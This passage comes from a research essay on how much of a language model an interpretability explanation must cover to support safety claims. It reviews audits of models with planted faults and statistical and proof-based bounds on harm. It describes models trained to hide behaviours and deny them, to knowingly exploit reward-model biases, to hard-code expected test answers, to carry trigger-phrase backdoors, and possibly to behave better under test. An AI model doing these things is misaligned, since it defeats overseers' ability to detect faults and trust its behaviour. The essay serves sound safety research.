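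The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on example conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. Many models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using either a weaker or a stronger method. These combinations gave four versions of each behaviour.

An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each audit, which counted as a success if any of them was right. The table shows some of the success rates and what they would mean for an overseer who initially thought a model had a 10 per cent chance of having such a fault, assuming auditors never flagged a sound model.

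| Audit | Share of audits that found the behaviour | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only, all models | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Best tool, easiest group of models | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Average over all tools, hardest group of models | 22.2% | 8.0% |

The same agent could look like a strong or a weak auditor depending on how the researchers had built the target models. The easiest models to audit had learned the behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confessing, while the hardest had learned it from conversations and received the stronger training. Nobody knows which group a dangerous fault in a real model would resemble, so an overseer can't tell which result applies.

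In some ways, these rates overstate how well an auditor would do on a real model. The agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour, and it could be wrong nine times and still succeed. An auditor of a real model would not know whether there was anything to find, and would sometimes raise a false alarm about a sound model. But Claude Haiku 4.5 is a weak model by the standards of late 2026, and a more capable agent might find more.

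Other audits also suggest that no single success rate describes an auditing method. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports audits of 163 models with planted biases about race, gender or age. Agents found racial biases most often and age biases least often. Models that stated their bias more often were much easier to catch by questioning (a correlation of 0.79). Among the models with a gender bias, one of the tools that read internal activity revealed less about the bias in those that had kept more of the original model's chat quality. A fault that does little damage to a model's ordinary behaviour may therefore be harder to find.

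Human auditors also failed on 114 of 155 chances (74 per cent) to identify a planted fault in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, a November 2026 study by Shenoy, Zang and colleagues.

### What tools for looking inside the model add

The best tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests worked without looking inside the target model. A second language model wrote many varied openings of texts, which the target model then continued as plain text instead of as a chat assistant. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents often showed it in these continuations.

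The researchers also gave the agent five tools that work on a model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders. On the easiest models, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They hardly changed the success rate on models that had learned from conversations and received the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

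A tool can lower an auditor's success rate by producing false leads. One of the five tools adds a pattern to the model's activations that is meant to make the model more honest. When it was used, the models' outputs often described misalignment that the models did not have. The agent wasted time investigating these false reports, and its success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent.

Sparse autoencoders helped little on average, but they made a large difference to some audits. One planted behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation, which appeared only when a user asked about specific laws. In the version that was easiest to audit, the agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 attempts by chatting alone. With an autoencoder, it identified the behaviour in eight of 16 attempts, after finding features related to AI governance and criticism of governments and then asking the model about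 AI policy.

In another case, a model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that contained the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed features for the format of programming competitions, a good clue, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Explaining more of the model would not have helped, because the explained part already contained evidence of the fault and the agent didn't recognise it.

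Auditors also find different faults when their tools have different coverage. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program that used a fixed set of scenarios. The overall success rate fell slightly, from 35.5 to 30.9 per cent. The agent identified a tendency to agree with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17, but identified a tendency to withhold information that might lead to harm to animals in only 37, down from 60. Half of the agents that read the summaries then tested ideas suggested by Petri, such as whether the model tried to preserve itself. An auditor with partial evidence may therefore look mainly for the faults which that evidence suggests.

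Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got a more encouraging result with their method of describing activations in words. Their agents audited the hidden-objective model that Anthropic introduced in 2025. Researchers trained this model on documents about an invented study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models share 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model then learned to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

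An agent succeeded only if it discovered the root cause, which was that the model knowingly exploited errors in how reward models score answers. Finding a single bias, such as chocolate in recipes, was not enough. Agents with the descriptions found the root cause more often than those without, and could do so even with no access to the training data. Giving agents a sparse autoencoder did not reliably improve their results. They found features for single biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of a biased reward model.

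An auditor in that position would have an accurate account of several odd habits but not of the objective behind them. The descriptions of activations had a similar gap. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their method on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, the descriptions often mentioned particular biases but never reward models. The root cause appeared only in descriptions of a layer just before the middle. The researchers knew from earlier work which layer to use, but an auditor looking for an unknown fault would not.

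The descriptions had little effect on how many biases the agents found, and mainly helped them connect an observed habit to its cause. They also helped agents that could search all of the training data. These agents tended to look mostly in the data from the later stages of training, but the invented study was in the earlier data. Agents that could search only the earlier data often found the study almost at once, so the descriptions didn't help them.

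### Behaviours that nobody planted

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as whether that model is keeping a secret. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* reported strong results on auditing tasks such as uncovering secret knowledge or misalignment that researchers had added through further training. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, oracles were one of the two best tools for looking inside a model and beat chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours.

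Activation oracles make many mistakes, and an auditor can't easily tell which answers to believe. Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles, which were correct on 17 to 65 per cent of samples. For free-text answers, the best guide to reliability was how often the oracle gave the same answer when asked twenty times. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) applies a similar check to a game in which a model hides a secret word. Accepting an answer only when ten attempts agree raises the share of accepted answers that are correct, but leaves more of the secret words unfound. An overseer who saw only the accepted answers would overestimate how well the oracle performs.

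In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked whether such tools also help with behaviours that nobody planted. Several of these researchers had helped develop the tools they tested, so they had no obvious reason to make the tools look bad. Their program searches a model's responses to real users for something unexpected, then edits the prompt and measures whether the behaviour changes.

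In one case, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain code containing a function that produces random numbers. It gave the wrong range for these numbers in 26 of 30 responses. When the function's two settings were renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses, so the original names had evidently caused it.

The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into test questions. An AI agent read the original conversation and estimated how likely a particular edit was to change the model's behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also consult an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or the method of describing activations in words.

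None of the three tools improved the agents' predictions. This held for both models the researchers studied in detail and for agents from three companies. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 work overnight trying to improve the instructions and settings for each tool, but the agents' predictions still didn't improve.

The agents did pay attention to the tools, which sometimes revealed useful information but at other times missed it or misled them. The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour itself, but rarely connected the two. Among edits that changed the behaviour, the written descriptions of activations explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6 per cent. An auditor could therefore read a long and mostly accurate list of what the model represented internally without learning why it acted as it did.

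Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted faults are easier to find because narrow training tends to leave the model with an active concept unrelated to the conversation. In the secret-word game, for example, an auditor can look for a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. Natural behaviour is usually a response to something in the prompt, so nothing looks out of place. If this explanation is right, success rates from audits of planted faults overstate how often auditors would find faults that arise naturally.

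The tools might still help auditors think of possible causes, even if they can't show which one is right. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four examples that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

Looking inside a model may still be useful despite these results. The researchers did not let the agents change the prompt or the activations, since that would have come close to revealing the answer, and nobody knows how well even a perfect tool could do under that restriction. All three tools read activations, so methods that trace a model's circuits might do better. The test also covered only behaviours that researchers could explain by editing prompts, whereas auditors most need these tools when no such check is available.

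### An experiment that would measure false assurance

None of these studies varied an explanation's coverage while holding its precision fixed and measured how safe people believed the model to be. Kulesza and colleagues came closest, but they asked about trust in explanations of song choices. The planted-fault audits measured whether auditors found a fault, and the prediction tests measured how well people or agents understood a model. The studies therefore give only indirect evidence for Barez and colleagues' fear that partial explanations give overseers false confidence in a model's safety.

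In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could tell auditors that one in ten models of a certain kind has a fault, which is equally likely to be anywhere in the model. Each auditor would then receive an equally precise explanation that shows no problem and covers 5, 30 or 90 per cent of the model. If auditors recognise 90 per cent of the faults in the part covered, the correct estimates of the remaining risk are 9.6, 7.5 and 2.1 per cent.

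The difference between these figures and the auditors' own estimates would measure their false assurance. An auditor who put the risk at 3 per cent after reading the explanation with 30 per cent coverage would be underestimating it by 4.5 percentage points. Similar estimates from all three groups would suggest that the auditors were ignoring coverage. Telling half of each group the coverage figure would show whether disclosing it is enough to correct the mistake.

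## How much coverage oversight would need

In the experiment just proposed, auditors can work out the remaining risk because the researchers tell them how common faults are and where they might be. An overseer of a real model knows neither, but can still calculate the highest harm rate that an explanation does not rule out, and from that the coverage a decision requires. Coverage here is a share of the requests people send.

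### The worst case

Suppose an explanation predicts safe behaviour for a share *c* of requests, and its predictions have a precision of *r*. The model is then safe in a share *cr* of all requests. In the worst case it does harm in all the others, which include both the explanation's mistakes and the requests it doesn't cover:

harm rate ≤ 1 − *cr*

| Precision | 5% coverage | 50% coverage | 95% coverage | 99.99% coverage |
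|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95.05% | 50.5% | 5.95% | 1.01% |
| 100% | 95% | 50% | 5% | 0.01% |

Perfecting the explanation hardly changes the worst case at 5 per cent coverage but lowers it about a hundredfold at 99.99 per cent.

To guarantee at most one harmful answer in 10,000, a perfectly precise explanation must cover at least 99.99 per cent of requests. An explanation with 99 per cent precision can't give that guarantee even if it covers every request, because its mistakes could hide harm in one request in 100.

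If an explanation covers 5 per cent of requests, the worst case is that the model harms people in the other 95 per cent. Nobody expects this of a model on sale. The worst case is so high because it ignores all evidence except the explanation, which makes it a useful check. Anyone who reads the explanation and concludes that the harm rate is below one in 10,000 must be relying on other evidence, usually tests.

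### Testing the unexplained part

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a rule for surgeons who have not yet had some disastrous complication. After *n* operations without it, the risk is at most about 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate is *h*, the chance of *n* clean results is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *h* is about 3/*n*. A higher rate would probably have produced at least one bad result, so the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than about 3/*n*.

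An auditor can apply the rule to the requests that an explanation doesn't cover. If *h* is now the highest harm rate that the tests allow among those requests, then

harm rate ≤ *c*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *c*)*h*

With 30,000 clean tests of randomly chosen unexplained requests, *h* is 1 in 10,000. If the explanation covers 95 per cent of requests and is never wrong, the overall limit is 5 per cent of *h*, or 5 in a million. Without the tests, the overall limit would be 5 per cent.

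Coverage and testing can therefore replace each other. The table shows how many clean tests an auditor needs to guarantee at most one harmful answer in a million, assuming the explanation contains no mistakes.

| Coverage | Clean tests needed in the unexplained part |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000,000 |
| 5% | 2,850,000 |
| 50% | 1,500,000 |
| 95% | 150,000 |
| 99% | 30,000 |

An explanation with 5 per cent coverage saves the auditor 5 tests in every 100, while one with 99 per cent coverage saves 99.

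This reduction in testing disappears if the evidence for the explanation's precision also comes from tests. Suppose the auditor claims a precision of 100 per cent because another 30,000 tests, all on explained requests, found no harm. By the rule of three, the harm rate among explained requests could then also be as high as 1 in 10,000, so the overall limit goes back up to 1 in 10,000. The auditor has now run 60,000 tests, which would have given a limit of 1 in 20,000 if they had been spread at random over all requests, with no explanation. An explanation reduces the testing needed only if something other than sampling, such as a proof, supports its precision.

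Part of the loss in this example comes from adding two cautious limits together. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that such caution compounds, so the total is more cautious than the analyst's chosen 5 per cent error rate implies. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue that using 95 per cent limits out of caution can backfire when they are used in a later decision. After 30,000 clean tests the limit is 1 in 10,000, but an analyst who began by treating every possible harm rate as equally likely would now expect a rate of about 1 in 30,000. The paper recommends starting from real knowledge instead, which here could mean the harm rates of similar models. An overseer enforcing a maximum harm rate needs the limit, but the expected rate and the uncertainty around it are more useful for comparing the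 model's risks with its benefits.

### What the limit leaves out

The limit of 5 in a million applies only if people keep sending the same mix of requests. If the mix changes but no kind of request becomes more than ten times as common, the harm rate can rise at most tenfold, to 50 in a million. A kind of request that nobody sent before the tests has no such multiple, so the tests provide no limit for it.

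A trigger phrase that ordinary users type once in a billion requests adds one harmful answer per billion. A model could therefore have 5,000 such faults, each with its own phrase, and still meet a limit of 5 in a million. An attacker who knew one of the phrases could push the harm rate far above the limit. The limit is also valid only if the tester recognises every harmful answer and the model doesn't behave better when it detects a test.

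Tests are also poor at estimating the probability of very rare events. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, show that for an event rarer than 1 in *N*, an estimate from *N* samples is worse than guessing zero. Their alternative starts from a mathematical description of how the inputs vary and uses the weights to calculate, layer by layer, how the activations vary, without running any inputs through the network. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, it estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with an error of less than 30 per cent.

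This could eventually help with dangers too rare to appear in any test. But the networks were untrained, with random weights. The researchers say their method has good guarantees only for such networks, and that trained ones will probably require information about how training shaped the weights.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

An auditor who has traced the mechanisms behind many of a model's answers will want to know how often the next request would use a mechanism they haven't traced. Ecologists have the same problem with species they haven't yet found. *STADS* (2018), short for "software testing as species discovery", applies their statistics to estimate how much a program's testers have missed.

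One of its tools is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. Imagine that an auditor has traced 10,000 prompts and that 120 of them each needed a mechanism that no other prompt needed. The chance that the next prompt needs an unseen mechanism is then about

120 / 10,000 = 1.2%

To see why, the auditor can remove one prompt at random and treat it as the next to arrive. That prompt needs a mechanism missing from the other 9,999 only if it is one of the 120. The auditor should therefore expect to find a new mechanism about once in every 83 prompts, and can make this estimate without knowing how many mechanisms the model has.

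*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that if testing has found no errors, the Good-Turing estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next test will find one. For 10,000 clean prompts, the rule of three gives a much lower limit, 0.03 per cent, because it covers only harmful answers. The Good-Turing estimate of 1.2 per cent covers every unseen mechanism, and most of these are probably harmless. It is more useful when auditors can tell that a mechanism is new but not whether it is dangerous.

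The estimate has the same weaknesses as other tests on random requests. It also does not show whether the missing 1.2 per cent is one mechanism or thousands. A harder problem for language models is deciding what counts as one mechanism. An auditor who divides mechanisms more finely will find more that occur only once, and the estimate will rise even though the model has not changed. Tracing all 10,000 prompts would also be beyond current methods, since attribution graphs have given useful insight for only a minority of prompts.

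### How far to extend an explanation

Making an explanation cover more cases usually makes it less precise. Researchers in selective prediction, who study systems that can decline to answer, show this tradeoff with a risk-coverage curve. They sort the cases from most to least confident prediction, then plot the error rate against the share of cases answered. Weiss's results for sets of rules, which became less precise as they covered more cases, form such a curve.

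The next table gives invented results for an explanation that predicts safe behaviour on 10,000 requests. The table counts every mistake as a harmful answer. The last column assumes 30,000 clean tests of the requests left over, except in the final row, where there are none.

| Coverage | Mistakes | Error rate | Highest harm rate, rest untested | Highest harm rate, rest tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
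| 20% | 2 | 0.1% | 80.02% | 0.028% |
| 50% | 25 | 0.5% | 50.25% | 0.255% |
| 80% | 160 | 2% | 21.6% | 1.602% |
| 100% | 600 | 6% | 6% | 6% |

The widest version is best if nobody tests the requests it leaves out, because every correct prediction removes one possible harm, but with the tests, the narrowest version in the table is best. The auditor would get an even lower limit, 0.01 per cent, by ignoring the explanation and applying the tests to all requests. An explanation that is wrong even once in 1,000 cases is too imprecise to improve on that many tests.

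The error-coverage curves of two explanations can also cross. One explanation might have an error rate of 0.1 per cent at 20 per cent coverage and 8 per cent at full coverage, while the other has 1 per cent and 3 per cent at the same coverage levels. Neither is better for every purpose, and a single average would hide the difference, so an overseer needs the whole curve, or at least the point on it at the error rate acceptable for the decision.

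### Proofs that cover every input

A proof can support an explanation's precision without any sampling. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations of small networks into proofs about how often those networks are right. They trained 151 networks to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of the about 16.8 million possible inputs.

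The explanation is simply that the network gives larger numbers more attention, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and copies the number that gets the most. The researchers used this to reduce the number of cases they had to check. For example, they proved that a network of this design gets an input right if it gets certain related inputs right, each with at most three different numbers, so they had to check only those simpler inputs.

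The proofs used worst-case values for anything the explanation left out, so they hold for all 16.8 million inputs, however incomplete the explanation is. But an incomplete explanation gives a weaker guarantee.

| Type of proof | Calculations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use nearly all of it | 2 million | 70.2% |
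| The same, without one mathematical refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |
| A cruder approximation of one part | 2 million | 0.0003% |

Even the second proof allows an error rate of 4.7 per cent, about 60 times the real one. Gross and colleagues also counted how many numbers are still needed to describe the network's behaviour fully, given a proof's assumptions. This "unexplained dimensionality" was about a billion for the proof that tries every input and about 16,000 for the second proof. It is one of the few measures of what an explanation leaves out that don't depend on a choice of features.

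Gross and colleagues identify compounding errors as the main obstacle to larger proofs. When they simplified several parts of a network at once, each simplification caused only a small error, and in practice the errors did not build up. But in the proof they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in real networks.

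Later studies applied the method to harder tasks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. Earlier researchers had described one layer's inputs and outputs but not what it did in between. The paper found that each neuron computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and that together the rectangles approximate the total area. This explanation made it possible to put an upper limit on the layer's error across all inputs without running each one.

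Wu, Jaburi and colleagues built an idealised network from their explanation of the networks that combine rearrangements of five cards. They calculated how far the idealised network's score for the right answer exceeded its highest score for a wrong one, and how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Where that difference was too small to change which answer scored highest, the real network had to be right. Checking the network this way was only three times as fast as trying all the inputs.

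All these proofs began with people working out an explanation by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how a program could build one from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features for many layers. The proof limits the error layer by layer:

error after this layer ≤ *K* × error before it + new error

Here *K* is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If *K* were 2 in each of ten layers, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to more than 10 even if no layer added any error of its own. For a small model that writes children's stories, the researchers got useful limits for single layers but none for the whole model. Even if someone solved this problem, proving that a large language model won't cause a particular harm would require an exact definition of that harm, whereas "the largest of four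 numbers" is already exact.

### Proofs that cover some inputs

A less ambitious approach is to prove a rule for one region of possible inputs and then measure how many real inputs fall inside it. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that learns rules about a network's neurons, such as "if these neurons are active and those are not, the network answers 'five'". The tool then passes the rules to a verifier, a program that searches for counterexamples and can sometimes prove that none exist.

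In a network that reads handwritten digits, the best rule for the digit five had 100 per cent precision and 78 per cent recall on new images, and the verifier proved the rule in 15 seconds. A rule for the digit two had 95 per cent precision and 18 per cent recall, and after 20 minutes the verifier had ruled out only six of the nine possible wrong answers.

If one image in ten shows a five, the proved rule covers about 8 per cent of all images. The guarantee may cover fewer, because the proof applies only within the range of pixel and neuron values found in the training images that fit the rule. Even for those images, the network's answer could be wrong, because the proof guarantees only that it will answer "five".

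Gopinath and colleagues tried the tool on a much larger model that matches images with captions, without attempting a proof. They looked for rules that predict when the model tells cars from trucks correctly. Their main rule was right on every training image it covered but on only 67 per cent of the new ones. The reported figures imply that the model was right on 100 of the 149 new images, also 67 per cent. The rule therefore had a lift of 1, meaning it did not help predict when the model would be right, and the training results had not shown this.

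Verifiers can also check circuits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proved that an image model and one of its circuits give similar outputs for each image in a continuous range. Circuits found by the usual sampling methods could stop matching the model after a tiny change to the image.

For language models, the proved regions are so far very small. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined two attention heads in GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had described as detecting repeated words. For each of 60 sentences, Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that each head would keep attending most to the same word under tiny changes in the numbers that represent the words. They succeeded for all 60 sentences with one head but for only one sentence with the other, so two heads with the same label differed greatly in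 reliability. When they allowed changes four times as large, the proofs failed for both heads.

Even those larger changes were at most 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest different word. No other real sentence, not even one that differs by a single word, falls inside the proved regions. The regions cover practically none of the requests people might send.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used regions large enough to include sentences with synonyms swapped in. Replacing one word with a synonym could change, on average, about nine of the 20 sparse autoencoder features most active in GPT-2, and rephrasing the whole sentence could change about 15. In their main example, a request about growing a pathogen activates features for dangerous cultures, but after a small change in wording the main features are about workplace culture. An auditor relying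 on the features would have blocked the original request and allowed the reworded one.

Ladner and Althoff then trained an autoencoder to copy the model well throughout such regions. This reduced the verifier's upper bound on the error by about 90 per cent. But they could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that the feature would stay in the top 20 for every choice of synonyms. They attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, whose next-word prediction changed after 21 per cent of the single-synonym replacements. Their verifier also can't yet check a whole language model, so it handles one layer at a time.

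### What aircraft software suggests

Aviation regulators have required a form of coverage for decades. DO-178C, a standard that American and European regulators accept for software in civil aircraft, bases the requirement on the worst effect a failure could have. The last column of the table shows the fewest tests needed for a simple rule, "sound the alarm if the aircraft is low, and slow, and its wheels are up".

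| Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must do | Tests for the alarm rule |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Show that each condition can change the result by itself | 4 |
| Hazardous | Make every decision come out both ways | 2 |
| Major | Run every statement in the program | 1 |
| Minor | No requirement | 0 |

More dangerous failures call for a stricter kind of coverage rather than a higher percentage. In each of the first three rows, engineers have to reach 100 per cent or justify whatever they leave uncovered.

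They also aren't allowed to write tests just to reach that figure. They first write tests from the requirements, which describe what the software is for, and then look for code that those tests never ran. If they find any, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose and should be removed. Nobody writes a requirement for each weight in a neural network, so an auditor who finds an unexplained part can't trace it to a purpose in this way.

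The standard also doesn't convert coverage into a failure rate. Regulators want an aircraft system to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, tests could show this only after 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Coverage is a check on the rest of the engineering work, which includes reviews, detailed requirements and backup systems.

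Research on ordinary software supports giving coverage a modest role. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes made 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs, planted small faults in the programs and counted how many each set caught. Sets with higher coverage caught more faults, but largely because they contained more tests. Among sets of the same size, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was low to moderate, and stricter kinds of coverage did not predict success any better. The faults were artificial, and the result might differ for other kinds of program. But code coverage is far easier to define than coverage of a neural network, so there is little reason to expect neural network coverage to predict safety better.

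### Fixed thresholds or thresholds based on harm

A coverage threshold is the minimum coverage an explanation must reach before it may support a safety claim. A regulator could set one figure for all models, say 95 per cent. Developers would know in advance what to aim for and could not argue for a lower figure once they had seen their results. But with 95 per cent coverage, the worst case can be 6 per cent or 5 in a million, depending on how precise the explanation is and how the part it leaves out was tested.

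The alternative is to decide first how much harm is tolerable and calculate the coverage from that. With a perfectly precise explanation and *n* clean tests of the unexplained part,

minimum coverage = 1 − (tolerable harm rate × *n* / 3)

The limits in this table are illustrations.

| Harm | Tolerable rate | Minimum coverage, rest untested | Minimum coverage, 30,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
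| A clumsy translation | 1 in 100 | 99% | 0% |
| A wrong dose of medicine | 1 in 100,000 | 99.999% | 90% |
| Help with a weapon of mass destruction | 1 in 100 million | 99.999999% | 99.99% |

For translation, tests are enough without an explanation. For help with the weapon, even after 30,000 clean tests, an overseer would need far more coverage than any current explanation of a language model provides. The calculation also understates the coverage needed in that case, because people who want such help will search for a request that works. An overseer worried about that harm needs protection that doesn't depend on coverage.

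Thresholds based on harm require somebody to choose the tolerable rates, and a developer has an interest in calling a harm minor. Also, nobody can set a rate for an unforeseen harm. Regulators could reduce the room for argument by copying the aviation standard, with a few fixed levels and a public rule for assigning harms to them. That seems better than a single figure, which would be needlessly strict for translation and far too weak for weapons.

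Even for simple classifiers, theory does little to identify which models could meet a coverage threshold. Under Mullins's definition, an explainable classifier has a rule for nearly every input, but those rules can be as narrow as needed. Mullins considered requiring each rule to cover a minimum share of inputs, but found that the mathematics no longer worked because it relies on fitting a smaller rule wherever two rules overlap. How to include a minimum is still an open problem.

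Any threshold also gives developers a reason to raise measured coverage without explaining more. They could add a default rule, merge the kinds of behaviour they haven't explained, or make predictions so vague that almost any answer fits. Ladner and Althoff describe an extreme case, an explanatory network built so that the same harmless features are active for every input. It would get a perfect score for stability under rewording, even if the model it was meant to explain was dangerous. Programmers can similarly inflate code coverage by writing tests that run every line but never check the results.

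Some of these tricks fail if the auditor chooses the requests after the developer has submitted the explanation, and measures precision and lift on the same requests. The auditor would still miss a fault that none of those requests triggers. Inozemtseva and Holmes advise programmers to use coverage to find the parts of a program that need more tests, rather than as a quality target. Applied to explanations of AI models, this means that low coverage would be a good reason to withhold approval, but an auditor who found high coverage would still need to examine other evidence.

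## Reporting and handling the unexplained part

No current explanation of a language model covers enough of the model to support a decision about serious harm, so any audit that uses one leaves part of the model unexplained. The auditor can at least tell the overseer which cases the explanation doesn't cover. The developer can then send those cases to a person, monitor them for unusual activity or test them more heavily.

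### Wording a finding

Barez and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports results about a model's internals state what fraction of its behaviours, features or computations they examined, and with which tools. For example, researchers would write that they found no deception circuit among the parts and connections with the top 10 per cent of attribution scores, rather than that no such circuit exists. These scores estimate how much each part contributed to an output.

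Suppose an auditor has written that "the model has no mechanism for deception". A version with the recommended details might read as follows (the figures are invented):

> We looked for a mechanism for deception in version 3 of the model. We traced its answers to 2,000 prompts, half from real customers and half written to tempt it to deceive, and inspected the 10 per cent of parts and connections that contributed most to each answer. We found no such mechanism there. We did not inspect the other 90 per cent. Our tracing tool works on a simplified copy of the model, which fails to reproduce 20 per cent of the variance in its activations. When we tried the same procedure on ten models with planted deception, we found the deception in four.

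These details change what an overseer can conclude. Attribution scores depend on the prompts used, so a mechanism that stayed inactive on all 2,000 prompts would be in the part nobody inspected. The clean result also applies to the simplified copy, which may lack a mechanism the model has.

The trial on planted faults is the most useful detail because it estimates the chance that the procedure would find a fault. If the overseer thought there was a 10 per cent chance of deception, and a procedure with a 40 per cent success rate found none, that chance would fall to about 6 per cent. But ten models are too few for a reliable estimate, and the true success rate could be between about 12 and 74 per cent.

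A report should also describe the inputs behind each finding. Partial dependence plots, for example, show how a model's predictions vary with one detail, such as a driver's age. To draw the plot, a program puts each age in turn into every customer's record and averages the predictions. Some of the resulting records describe impossible people, such as a young driver with decades of experience. Huang and Hooker, who study insurance pricing, found that a company can change a model's predictions for these impossible people until the plot looks neutral on age, while predictions for real customers stay largely the same.

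Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to list whatever the auditors left out and why, for instance because they lacked resources or the company refused them access. They also want findings to lapse when the conditions behind them no longer hold. In the example above, the finding would not apply to version 4 of the model.

A company can word its report honestly and still commission an audit of the harmless part of its model, then publish the good result. Brundage and colleagues warn that narrow scopes can let companies meet their commitments "in form but not in substance", so they want auditors to be free to widen an inquiry as it proceeds. They also want auditors to write down their questions, measures and success criteria before seeing any results. An auditor who did this could not decide afterwards that the parts with awkward results were outside the audit.

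### How financial auditors look for what is missing

Financial auditors have a similar problem, because every entry in a company's accounts can be correct while a large debt is missing. International auditing standards therefore treat accuracy and completeness as separate claims, and auditors test them in opposite directions. To test accuracy, an auditor picks entries from the accounts and looks for the matching invoices. This can't reveal a debt that nobody recorded, so to test completeness the auditor starts outside the accounts, with delivery notes, suppliers' statements or payments made after the end of the year, and checks that the accounts include each one.

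An auditor of an AI model can work in both directions too. To test precision, the auditor would start from the explanation and check cases it applies to, as the bank's auditor did with the 50 balance requests. To test coverage, the auditor would take a random sample of the model's answers, or a list of past incidents, and count how many the explanation accounts for.

Financial auditors also have standard ways to report a gap. The last column of the table lists possible equivalents for a safety claim about a model.

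| Opinion | When a financial auditor gives it | Possible equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The evidence supports the accounts as a whole | Coverage is high enough for the claim, and other evidence agrees |
| Qualified | There is a serious gap or error, but it affects only a limited area | The claim holds except for requests in Welsh, which nobody could test |
| Disclaimer | The gap is so wide that the auditor can't form an opinion | The unexplained part could contain faults affecting almost any behaviour |
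| Adverse | The accounts are seriously wrong throughout | The evidence shows that the claim is false |

An auditor whose only evidence is an incomplete explanation of a language model's internals should issue a disclaimer of opinion on whether the model contains a mechanism for deception. A qualified opinion would imply that the auditor knows which behaviours the unexplained part affects, and nobody can yet show that.

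The comparison with accounting is limited because accountants can express every item in money and set an amount below which errors don't matter, while researchers have no agreed unit for a model's computation. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors of advanced AI also lack generally accepted criteria detailed enough to apply. They recommend a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies.

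### When no explanation applies

A developer can also use an explanation's limits while the model is running. If the explanation is a set of rules, a program can check whether a request meets the conditions of any rule. If the request meets none, the system can decline to answer or pass it to a person.

Reporting what the medicine rule leaves unexplained requires a different default rule. The default "otherwise, the model gives no cautionary answer" raised coverage from 4 to 100 per cent by guessing. If the default is instead "otherwise, the answer is unexplained", coverage stays at 4 per cent and precision at 98 per cent. The results then show the other 9,600 requests as unexplained, so an overseer can see how many there are and read some of them. Using this catch-all rule amounts to making the open-world assumption.

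Sending every unexplained request to a person takes a lot of staff time when coverage is low. The bank's staff would have to handle 950 of its 1,000 messages, which leaves little reason to use the model. Even at 80 per cent coverage, they would handle 200. The bank could reduce this work by letting the model answer unexplained questions about opening hours and sending staff only the unexplained requests to move money. Someone would then have to decide which kinds of request the model can safely handle without an explanation of how it does so.

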